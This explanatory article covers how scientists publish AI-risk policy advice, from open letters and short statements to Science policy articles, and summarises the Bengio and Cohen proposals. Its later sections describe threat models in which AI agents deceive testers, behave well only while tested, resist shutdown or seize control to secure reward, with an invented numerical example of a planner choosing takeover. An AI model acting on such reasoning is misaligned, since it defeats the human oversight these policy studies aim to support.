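# How scientists publish policy recommendations on AI risk in journals and public statements

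## The forms that scientists' recommendations take

AI researchers often publicly advise governments and companies about the risks of AI. These risks include cyberattacks and engineered pandemics that AI makes easier, sudden job losses, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of the advice concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Recommendations range from safety tests and inspections to new laws and, in some cases, a halt to development.

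Scientists publish their recommendations in five main forms: policy articles in journals, papers from research institutes, assessment reports that governments commission, open letters, and short statements. Scientists gave the same kind of advice on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering decades earlier. Such advice on AI became frequent in 2023. TIME counted three prominent statements from AI experts between March and October of that year, and more have followed every year since.

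### From a finding to a recommendation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, such as break into computers. "This test misses some dangerous capabilities" is a finding, which other researchers can check by running the test on systems known to have such capabilities and counting how many it fails to detect. "Developers should carry the burden of proof" is a recommendation, which an experiment cannot establish. It means that a company would have to show that its system is safe before releasing it, instead of a regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

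To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new systems have a dangerous capability, and that the test catches 45 of them with no false alarms. Then 955 systems pass, and 5 of those, or about 1 in 190, are dangerous. All of this is still a finding, not a recommendation.

Whether 1 in 190 is tolerable depends on the harm. Most people would probably accept it for a system that writes convincing spam, but far fewer would for one that helps make a pandemic virus. So the argument requires a view of acceptable risk. It also requires a value judgement about whether it is worse to hold back some harmless and useful systems with a strict rule or to let some dangerous ones out with a loose rule, and about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

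A reader who agrees on both points can still reject the recommendation, because it also depends on a view of what institutions can do. Placing the burden of proof on developers achieves little unless an agency can understand their evidence and is free to reject it. When AI researchers proposed licences for the most capable future models in 2023, TIME reported that some AI developers and commentators warned licensing would favour large companies. Their objection concerned institutions rather than test results.

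The same finding would also support recommendations to pay for better tests, require a second independent test, make developers liable for damage, or wait. Even a lack of findings can support a recommendation. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, treats expert disagreement about risks such as loss of control as a reason for policymakers to speed up the production of evidence.

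The two can't be perfectly separated, because somebody chose which capabilities the test would cover, and "dangerous" is already a judgement. But a reader can usually tell which part of a sentence an experiment could disprove.

### The five forms

A policy article is a journal article that argues for a course of action and reports no new experiment. For AI, the best-known venue is the Policy Forum, the section of *Science* for short policy articles. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts report in *Engaging policy in science writing* that the journal's publisher has told authors that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged". Editors work on the text and often send it to outside reviewers. Authors hope to reach officials as well as other scientists, and some journals seek a wider audience. The quarterly *Issues in Science and Technology*, according to its *Editorial Information*,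 seeks articles that recommend actions by government, industry, academia and individuals.

Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015 and looked for a clear position, a named actor and a specific action. Slightly less than 27 percent had all three, and just over 40 percent took no position at all. "Developers should carry the burden of proof" meets only part of this standard, because it states a position without naming the legislature that should pass the rule or the agency that should judge the evidence. The sample covers all fields of science and predates the current debate on AI, so the percentages describe policy articles in general and don't measure how specific the AI articles are.

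The most prominent journal paper recommending policy on AI risk is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. They had released a first version in October 2023, which TIME at first reported as an open letter before printing a correction: "It is a paper, not an open letter." Several of its 24 authors had signed open letters that year, which may explain the mistake. *Science* had also published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, in April 2024.

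University centres and nonprofits publish institute papers directly, without a journal editor, so they decide how much checking the text gets. A recent example is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), on AI systems that do the research that produces better AI systems. GovAI is a research organisation that specialises in AI policy, and its web page for the paper mentions no outside review. The paper is addressed to policymakers, "including heads of government". Senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among its authors and signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026).

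Governments commission assessment reports to summarise the evidence, and these reports usually leave out recommendations. The countries that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the main one for AI, the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, a 300-page report by 96 experts, came out in January 2025 as reading for the next summit, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *final report of the ipcc of ai*, a law firm's commentary whose title compares it to the UN's climate panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report offers no specific policy recommendations, according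 to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the report's chair.

An open letter is a public text of reasons and requests that a small group drafts and many others sign to endorse. No review is required, so the checking is done mostly by people deciding whether to sign. Open letters can address companies, governments or both. In March 2023, signatories of one letter asked AI companies to pause the training of the largest models for six months. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on binding limits, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*. In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked both companies and governments for stricter containment of AI systems that can hack, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

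A short statement is one or a few sentences, which the drafters word so that people can sign for different reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously, according to TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*, so the sentence makes a value judgement without naming an addressee, an actor or an action. The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for something more specific, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) until certain conditions are met, according to Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve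 Wozniak to Steve Bannon*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies signed, falls between a letter and a short statement. It gives two paragraphs of reasons, as a letter would, but makes only one request, which is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories don't all want the same thing from it. In a published comment reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee said that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Short statements are designed to allow this kind of disagreement, so a signature on one is weak evidence of what the signatory believes beyond its text.

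### Pielke's four roles

A scientist who finds a flaw in a test doesn't have to recommend a law. In "Making sense of science in policy and politics", the last chapter of *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke argued that scientists can choose whether and how to engage in policy. He later set out the book's four roles again in a newsletter essay of the same title as the chapter. The roles are ideal types, so real people fit them only roughly.

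The pure scientist publishes the test's miss rate and has no wish to engage further. Pielke doubts that many such scientists exist, because funders expect research to have some relevance. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. If a minister asks how often the test fails, the arbiter tells him one time in ten.

An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, and so would argue that developers should carry the burden of proof. An honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies or widens the choice. She would present the burden-of-proof rule alongside better tests, liability and waiting, explain the likely consequences of each, and leave the decision to the minister. Pielke compares this to a travel website, which shows customers possible destinations without recommending one.

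Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a preference as if it were science. In the running example, an expert would be doing this by saying "the evidence shows that developers must carry the burden of proof". The evidence shows only a miss rate, and the view that developers must carry the burden is the expert's own preference.

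Open letters and short statements are mostly undisguised advocacy. Policy articles vary, and the Policy Forum articles that took no position look more like arbitration or brokering. Pielke thinks committees do both of those jobs better than individuals, who have biases and rarely know everything relevant. That is roughly the argument for assessment reports. But he has also accused one committee, the UN's climate panel, of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

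### Precedents before 2023

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, warned that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. It called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger, and in its resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully.

The scientists got their meeting in 1957, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, as Pugwash's *Manifesto* recounts. It grew into a series of conferences that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it is hard to say how much, since governments had their own reasons to want those treaties. It compares the conferences to today's International Dialogues on AI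 Safety between Chinese and Western scientists.

In 1974 leading biologists suspended work with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists join together from different organisms), and a committee of the US National Research Council called for an international meeting on the hazards. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The participants drew up guidelines for containing the modified organisms by physical and biological means. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, these became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and the meeting's broader implications remain controversial.

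The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organised two open letters on AI in 2015. In January the signatories asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month to fund it. In July AI researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate "beyond meaningful human control" (as quoted by TIME, which dates the letter to 2016). Governments then discussed such weapons at the UN for years without adopting a ban.

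These four cases are famous ones, so they are weak evidence of how often such appeals work. Still, the requests that were met quickly were for things scientists and their funders could do themselves: hold a conference, adopt lab rules, pay for research. Requests that required governments to bind themselves were met much later or not at all. Most of the documents below depend at least partly on governments.

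### Main AI documents, March 2023 to October 2026

| Document | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | Open letter | March 2023 |
| Statement on AI Risk (Center for AI Safety) | Short statement | May 2023 |
| *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | Policy article, first version | October 2023 |
| *Regulating advanced artificial agents* | Policy article | April 2024 |
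| International AI Safety Report, interim version | Assessment report | May 2024 |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | Policy article | May 2024 |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Assessment report | January 2025 |
| *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* | Policy article | July 2025 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Open letter | September 2025 |
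| Statement on Superintelligence | Short statement | October 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Assessment report | February 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Short statement | July 2026 |
| *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* | Institute paper | September 2026 |
| Scientists' letter on containing AI systems that can hack | Open letter | October 2026 |

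## How a policy article reaches a journal, and what peer review checks

The organisers of an open letter can publish it as soon as they have enough signatures. Scientists who write a policy article first have to persuade a journal's editors, who limit its length and may send it to outside experts. This can take months, but publication lets the scientists reach the journal's readers and gives them some of its standing. Ruhl and colleagues also describe the Policy Forum in *Science* as a place where scientists can write about policy without fear that others will accuse them of compromising their standards.

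### From proposal to press release

Some editors prefer to see an idea before a finished article. The editors of *Issues in Science and Technology* accept complete manuscripts but prefer to start with a two- or three-page outline that explains the problem and sketches the structure. *Nature* runs comparable opinion pieces in its Comment section. Its publisher says in *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?* that authors can submit Articles, Reviews, Perspectives and Matters Arising online, but that many other sections refuse unsolicited work or have their own requirements. Comment isn't one of those four formats, so an author may need to interest an editor before writing a Comment article.

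*Science* has two policy formats. A Policy Forum is based on published work, while a Policy Article presents new data, which makes it closer to a research paper. Both allow 2,000 to 3,000 words, up to 15 references and one or two figures, according to *Science Formatting Requirements*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, based on the journal's author pages as of October 2026. A research article has a similar word limit but allows about 50 references.

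Under these limits, an author with six recommendations has at most 500 words to cover the problem, the remedy and the objections for each. Fifteen references are too few to give a source for every factual claim.

The editors then choose. According to Ruhl and colleagues, *Science*'s publisher has told authors that a Policy Forum should analyse the policy implications of recent results or discuss how science and society intersect. Even a good policy proposal therefore has little chance if it has no science behind it. The cover letter gives the article's main point, mentions any earlier discussions with editors and lists colleagues who have seen the text. All authors also fill out a competing-interests form.

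Research articles in *Science* must pass outside review. The editors decide whether to seek it for commentary, which includes the Policy Forum. Ruhl and colleagues say the editors seek it "in many cases", so a reader can't tell from the section heading alone whether an outside expert checked a particular article.

Other policy journals are stricter. At *Behavioral Science & Policy*, two senior editors screen each manuscript, one for its scientific discipline and one for policy, according to the journal's *Information for Authors*. A second pair, divided the same way, then takes over, and any external review involves at least two outside referees. Most authors get a response within about 60 days. This arrangement ensures that someone who knows the relevant institutions reads the article, whereas a reviewer chosen for expertise in machine learning might not notice that an agency lacks the legal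 power to do what the article recommends.

*Science* allows authors to post research papers on preprint servers, websites for papers that haven't been peer reviewed. But according to Manusights, authors shouldn't post versions revised in response to reviewers while the journal is still considering the paper. They also mustn't give submitted or accepted papers to the press before publication. Journals commonly set an embargo, a time before which reporters can't publish anything about a paper, and universities time their press releases to match.

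A reader who disagrees with the published article can send *Science* a letter within three months of publication. The letter can be up to 300 words, about a tenth of the space allowed for the article.

### One article, from October 2023 to May 2024

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit. They also released a separate policy supplement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI directed readers to the supplement in its 2023 announcement, which has the same title as the paper. Stuart Russell, one of the 24 authors, told TIME that governments now understood the risks were real and were asking AI experts, "What is to be done?"

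Specialists would have found little new in the recommendations. TIME noted that they closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. The group that agreed to them was more novel, and included leading researchers from both China and the West.

The paper's tone helped to recruit at least one co-author. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of a robotics company, hadn't signed the earlier open letters. He told TIME that the paper's cautiously optimistic tone fitted his view better than their more alarming one. The paper also mentions possible human extinction, the subject of the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, but Abbeel was apparently willing to put his name to that warning in a text that also described how AI could help to cure diseases and raise living standards.

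Bengio and colleagues soon revised the text. In the launch version, they wanted governments to be prepared to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". In the preprint that followed (Bengio et al., 2023), they wanted governments to be prepared to halt both development and deployment, and to restrict the autonomy of AI systems in key roles. They added that companies should have to show their plans keep risks below an acceptable level. If they followed the journal's preprint rule, these changes didn't come from its reviewers.

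*Science* published the article on 20 May 2024, almost seven months after its first release and one day before the next AI safety summit, in Seoul. It had a new title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and a 25th author, the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, had died since the first release, and his co-authors paid tribute to him in the acknowledgments.

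By May the recommendations had become more detailed. The authors wanted developers to make safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that risk stays within set limits. They also wanted rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, according to the University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

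The final article also cited more recent evidence. The authors' copy has 95 references, compared with roughly 60 in the first versions. Some of the added sources were published after October 2023, such as the declaration governments adopted at Bletchley and a January 2024 study of AI models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. Others are guidance documents on safety cases for air traffic systems and infusion pumps. The journal limits policy pieces to 15 references, so most of the 95 presumably went into the supplementary materials.

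The copy also lists the authors' competing interests, such as Shai Shalev-Shwartz's job as chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The launch text listed only names. Disclosure is one clear benefit of publishing in a journal, because a reader can't easily find out 25 people's outside roles.

A smaller change affects how far readers can rely on the article. In October the authors called their text a "short consensus paper". In the abstract of the final version, which RAND reproduces on its page for *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), they acknowledge "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks. The change may have come from the authors, an editor or a reviewer. On the day of publication, Oxford's press office still described the article as an "expert consensus paper". Both descriptions can be true if the 25 authors agree but the wider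 field does not, though someone who saw only the press release would probably miss the distinction.

Universities write such press releases for reporters, and journal reviewers don't normally check them. In its release, Oxford offered two authors for interview and quoted eight. One of them, Jeff Clune, said that a breakthrough leading to rapidly self-improving AI "could happen any month". That was his own opinion, but a newspaper could easily attribute it to the paper in *Science*. The Vector Institute began its release, *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), with the five authors who were its own researchers, and noted that publication coincided with the Seoul summit.

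### What a reviewer can and can't check

Oxford's repository lists *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) as peer reviewed. The article's content gives a good idea of what the reviewers could have checked, but the label doesn't show what they objected to or how the authors responded.

Reviewers can most easily check whether the sources support the facts. According to the press release, only an estimated 1–3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The article's reference list includes two attempts to measure safety research, so a reviewer could look up the numbers and ask what counted as safety. Research on making image recognition more reliable might count under a broad definition but not a narrow one, which would change the percentage.

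The press release also compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines. A reviewer could confirm both figures, but that would not settle whether the institute's budget is too small, because the FDA's budget pays for a much wider range of work.

A reviewer can also check whether the parts of an argument fit together. Bengio and colleagues warned in the preprint that developers sometimes discover an AI system's capabilities only well after deployment. They also asked companies for if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability is found. These commitments do nothing when a test misses the capability. The preprint partly addresses this by calling for research on better tests, but a careful reviewer would still ask what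 should protect the public until those tests exist.

*Science* instructs authors to acknowledge other views, so reviewers have grounds to ask for missing objections. The October text doesn't mention the objection that licensing would favour large companies, although it asks regulators to spare small and predictable models undue bureaucracy. Bengio told TIME that the objection was a "completely false argument", because only companies developing the largest models would bear the burden. A reviewer could ask the authors to add both the objection and the reply without having to decide who was right.

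Peer review can't establish that a policy would work. A reviewer could verify that aviation regulators use safety cases, and could ask for evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. But even good evidence from aviation wouldn't show that they would work for AI. The preprint itself says that if companies developed advanced autonomous AI systems today, nobody would know how to test their safety properly. A safety case for such a system would therefore need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. Requiring one might still be good policy, since it would give developers a strong reason to find out how, but that is a prediction about how companies and regulators would behave.

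Peer review also doesn't show that a field agrees with an article. The usual two or three reviewers aren't a representative sample of the field, and a reviewer can recommend publishing an article while disagreeing with its conclusion. A survey is better evidence of agreement if it asks a broad range of people. TIME described the recommendations in the 2023 paper as the consensus of AI policy researchers concerned about extreme risks, which excludes researchers who weren't concerned about them.

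### How specific policy articles are, and who cites them

A recommendation can pass peer review and still be too vague for an official to use. Ruhl and colleagues measured how common this is in their study of 220 Policy Forum articles. They ranked an article "high" if it had a clear position, a named actor and a specific action, "medium" if it took a position but was unclear about the actors, the actions or both, and "low" if it took no position.

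An article on economic rewards for blood donors ranked high because it set out policies and suggested specific steps for the World Health Organization. An article on methane leaks from American natural gas systems ranked medium because it proposed specific actions but didn't specify who should take them. One on NASA's space science planning also ranked medium because it identified the key actors but called only for a dialogue between them. A study that mapped new businesses ranked low because it mentioned "important implications for policy-makers" without proposing anything.

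| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of articles | just under 27% | almost 33% | just over 40% |
| References that are to law and policy sources | over a third | just under 25% | 12% |
| Author affiliations in law or policy | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| Average citations in scientific journals | over 100 | 200 | over 250 |

The more specific articles relied much more on law and policy sources. Author teams differed less in make-up, and the difference in the table could easily be due to chance. Reading the relevant law may therefore matter more than adding a lawyer to the team, although Ruhl and colleagues advise scientists to collaborate with law and policy researchers.

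The most specific articles also received fewer than half as many scientific citations as the least specific. This remained true when the researchers accounted for a few articles with more than 1,000 citations each. Law journals cited the average Policy Forum article less than once, so they didn't make up the difference. Ruhl and colleagues think this may create a perverse incentive, because universities consider citations when deciding whom to promote.

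The researchers suggest two explanations. Scientists may find a detailed policy proposal less useful for their own research. Citations may also be a poor measure of influence outside universities, since an author who wants to change a rule may send the article directly to officials and not worry about who cites it. The researchers think most articles weren't more specific because some authors fear looking like advocates and others lack the necessary skills or resources. The same could be true of some editors and reviewers.

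The citation result isn't very strong. If the three groups had the same average, chance would produce differences this large about 4.6 percent of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5 percent. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the articles' topic or age, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers scored only the articles' content and don't claim that a high score makes an article more likely to change policy.

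Their test is still useful for reading articles on AI. Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and this request would probably pass all three parts. Their proposal that governments be prepared to license exceptionally capable systems is less specific, because they don't say which agency should grant licences or what a developer would have to do to get one.

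The *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues has 232 citations, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where two of the authors work. That is more than double the average for the most specific articles in the study. But AI researchers publish many papers, and several of the authors are among the most famous people in the field, so this count is weak evidence of whether other scientists reward specific recommendations.

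## What the journal articles recommend on governance and testing

Three policy articles in *Science*, from April 2024, May 2024 and July 2025, contain detailed plans for governing advanced AI. They differ on how much a safety test can show, and many of their policy differences follow from that. Their author lists overlap, though. Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell co-wrote both 2024 articles, and Dawn Song co-wrote the ones from May 2024 and July 2025.

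### Rules that tighten as AI improves

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (May 2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, begins with the pace of progress. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If these trends multiply, the effective computing power behind the leading models grows about tenfold a year. The authors think AI could outperform people across many critical fields in this decade or the next, though they don't claim to know when.

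They also argue that nobody can yet make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The score developers use to reward a system in training usually leaves out part of what they want, and the training data never cover every situation. A system that pursues the wrong goal and is very good at hacking, persuasion and planning could be very hard to stop. People might also hand over control voluntarily, since a company that pays staff to check its AI's decisions could lose business to one that doesn't.

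A reader could accept all of this and still prefer to wait, because the authors' case for rules also depends on the claim that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Someone who expects slow progress and expensive regulation could reasonably conclude the opposite. The automatic rules that the authors propose depend less on this claim, because the strict requirements apply only if AI reaches certain capability milestones. A sceptic who thinks AI will never reach them should expect the requirements never to apply.

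The best-known recommendation is to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would include studying how models reach their decisions, making them behave predictably in new situations, building better tests, and defending against misuse. Governments could also offer prizes or commit to buying a product before it exists. The paper proposing this doesn't explain how it arrived at a third, and describes the amount only as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de* (2026). Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less computing than training large models, so safety's share of the budget could be higher than 6 percent.

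"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also recommends that regulators find out what companies are building by protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, keeping a register of frontier systems and their data sets, and monitoring the use of supercomputers. It calls for outside auditors to have access from the start of development, so that they can work on site, inspect a model's internals and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). A model may refuse every dangerous request an auditor types in, and fine-tuning it can show whether it still has the dangerous ability.

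Developers would then have to make a safety case. Governments would set the limits on risk, employ experts to examine the case, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their safety claims proved false. Developers would also be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict.

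"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit the systems' autonomy in important roles, halt their development or deployment, and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. It calls on governments to build these powers now and use them if needed. Until the laws are complete, it says, companies should publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent experts scrutinise them. Regulators could then turn the best of these commitments into standards for every company.

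### Why passing a test proves little

It is easier to show by testing that an AI system can break into a computer than that it can't, because one successful break-in proves that it can. Bengio and colleagues describe current tests as spot-checks, which sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 different hacking tasks and it fails all of them. A model that succeeds at 1 percent of such tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing all 300, so the tester can't confidently rule out a 1 percent success rate. If users later tried a million similar tasks, that rate would mean about 10,000 successful attacks.

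The calculation also assumes that users will do the same kinds of things as the tester, but they may phrase a request differently, connect the model to new tools, or train it further. Bengio and colleagues mention that people quickly adapted GPT-4, which had little autonomy of its own, to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. Testers of the original model would have learned little about the adapted one.

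The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that tests with restricted computing budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate what AI agents can do. Newer models gain more from extra computing, so the gap between test scores and what a well-funded user could achieve may widen. Testers can at least partly fix this by spending more on computing.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should have to demonstrate safety because tests can miss capabilities. If a regulator must prove danger instead, every capability that the tests miss counts in the developer's favour, so poor tests lead to more approvals. Requiring the developer to demonstrate safety means that poor tests delay the product, which gives the developer a financial reason to improve them. Bengio and colleagues add that developers know their own systems well, and that governments may not be able to build the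 necessary expertise quickly.

The plan is weakest at its automatic triggers, which, like if-then commitments, fail if tests miss the capability meant to set them off. The paper recommends a large safety margin, so that strict rules start well below the dangerous level, and would shrink the margin as tests improve. But it doesn't list the milestones or say how large the margins should be. Their size matters politically as well as for safety, because automatic rules appeal to sceptics by imposing little burden until AI becomes dangerous, and a wider margin means the rules apply sooner to harmless systems.

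### Comparison with the 2023 survey

According to TIME, the article's first version closely matched an expert survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the researchers asked 92 experts about 50 practices for the companies trying to build AGI. The 51 who replied rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

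*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists all 50 statements in order of average agreement, so readers can check them against the final *Science* article.

| Recommendation in *Science* | Closest survey statement | Average | Rank of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Companies should run such tests | 1.9 | 2 |
| Outside auditors from the start of development | Companies should commission outside audits before deployment | 1.8 | 3 |
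| Mandatory incident reporting | Companies should report accidents and near misses | 1.7 | 10 |
| One third of budgets for safety | A "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety | 1.7 | 11 |
| Governments ready to halt development | Companies should pause if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 16 |
| Security against state-level hackers | Security should eventually match that of intelligence agencies | 1.4 | 25 |
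| Registration of frontier systems | Companies should register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 | 43 |
| Licences, liability, whistleblower protection | None | – | – |

TIME's remark is well supported on testing and auditing but less so on the powers of governments, because every statement in the survey was about what companies should do. The experts could support a company's decision to pause, for example, but no statement covered whether a government should be able to order a pause. Two statements that did involve a state body, on registering training runs and on giving notice before deployment, came near the bottom of the ranking, though both still had positive averages.

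The survey also gives the article only limited independent support. Russell and Hadfield, who co-wrote the article, are among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Agreeing that a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety is easier than agreeing that safety should get a third of the budget.

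### A ban on some planning agents

All of the testing problems above can occur with a system that isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, April 2024) deals with systems that might behave well during a test in order to pass it.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" is about long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the term in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent whose goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. Developers train reinforcement learning agents by giving them a numerical reward.

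The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers give an agent the goal of maximising its long-term reward, and people keep the ability to withhold that reward, for instance by switching the agent off.
2. An agent that plans much better than people can work out that they might do this.
3. If the agent has an opportunity to prevent it, by deceiving people or taking control of the machines it depends on, a plan that includes doing so can yield more reward.
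4. The agent can also work out that people are testing it and will deploy it only if it passes.
5. So its best plan is to behave well in the test, whatever it would do afterwards.

An invented example shows why it matters how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent collects one point a day and expects people to switch it off after 100 days, so it can expect 100 points if it cooperates. Suppose also that an attempt to take control would have a 20 percent chance of success and would bring 10,000 days of points, while failure would bring none. The attempt is worth 2,000 points on average, so a long-term planner would choose it. It would choose any attempt with more than a 1 percent chance of success. An agent that counts only today's points would cooperate, because cooperating brings a certain 1 point and the attempt brings an expected 0.2.

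Cohen has used this difference to design a safer kind of agent. It would work in a sealed room with one person, and its task would end before the door opened. The agent might be able to predict its effects on the outside world, but it would have no incentive to pursue them, because nothing that happened there could increase its reward. He concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses.

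The argument depends on several premises that a reader could question: the agent forms theories about the world at least as well as people do, has a real opportunity to take control, and treats interfering with its own reward as a possible way to score highly. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that humans often don't behave like this. Many people say they would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and he doesn't think brain science can yet explain why. If developers' training methods produced agents that resembled humans in this respect, the conclusion would be much weaker. He also thinks that safe long-term planning agents are possible in theory, but that nobody knows how to make them.

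CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's research centre, describes a dilemma in testing whether a system would escape human control, since finding out seems to require giving it the chance. A real chance could cause the disaster, but a capable agent may notice a fake one. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tricking agents could work for years and produce hundreds of encouraging papers, then fail with the first agent that recognised the trick.

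Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new agent would seize control if it could. If a test exposes nine out of ten such agents and never fails a safe one, passing it lowers the chance to about 1 percent. But if every dangerous agent recognises the test and behaves well, every agent passes and the chance remains 10 percent.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen described how this might work. Lawmakers would put the definition into law, list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, and estimate how much computing and what kind of training could produce them. Nobody would then be allowed to build a long-term planning agent with that much computing. The US could also restrict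 other countries' access to the hardware or sign treaties that allow inspection.

The ban would exempt systems too small to be dangerous and systems that only imitate people, since Cohen expects imitators to do roughly what people would do. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents, and would relax it once researchers could verify that an agent was safe. He also said the idea might need more academic scrutiny before it became law.

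The exemption for imitation covers less today than it would have when Cohen gave the interview. He described the chatbots of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitating human text. By December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was writing that large-scale reinforcement learning can substantially raise a model's capabilities, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This makes it harder for a regulator to decide whether the exemption covers today's models, though it doesn't make them long-term planning agents in Cohen's sense.

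### The objection to computing thresholds

Cohen and colleagues suggest identifying dangerous agents by how they were made, without testing them. They would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources to make that possible. This avoids the problem of deception, because an agent can't disguise how much computing its developers have already used. But it works only if the amount of computing is a good guide to capability.

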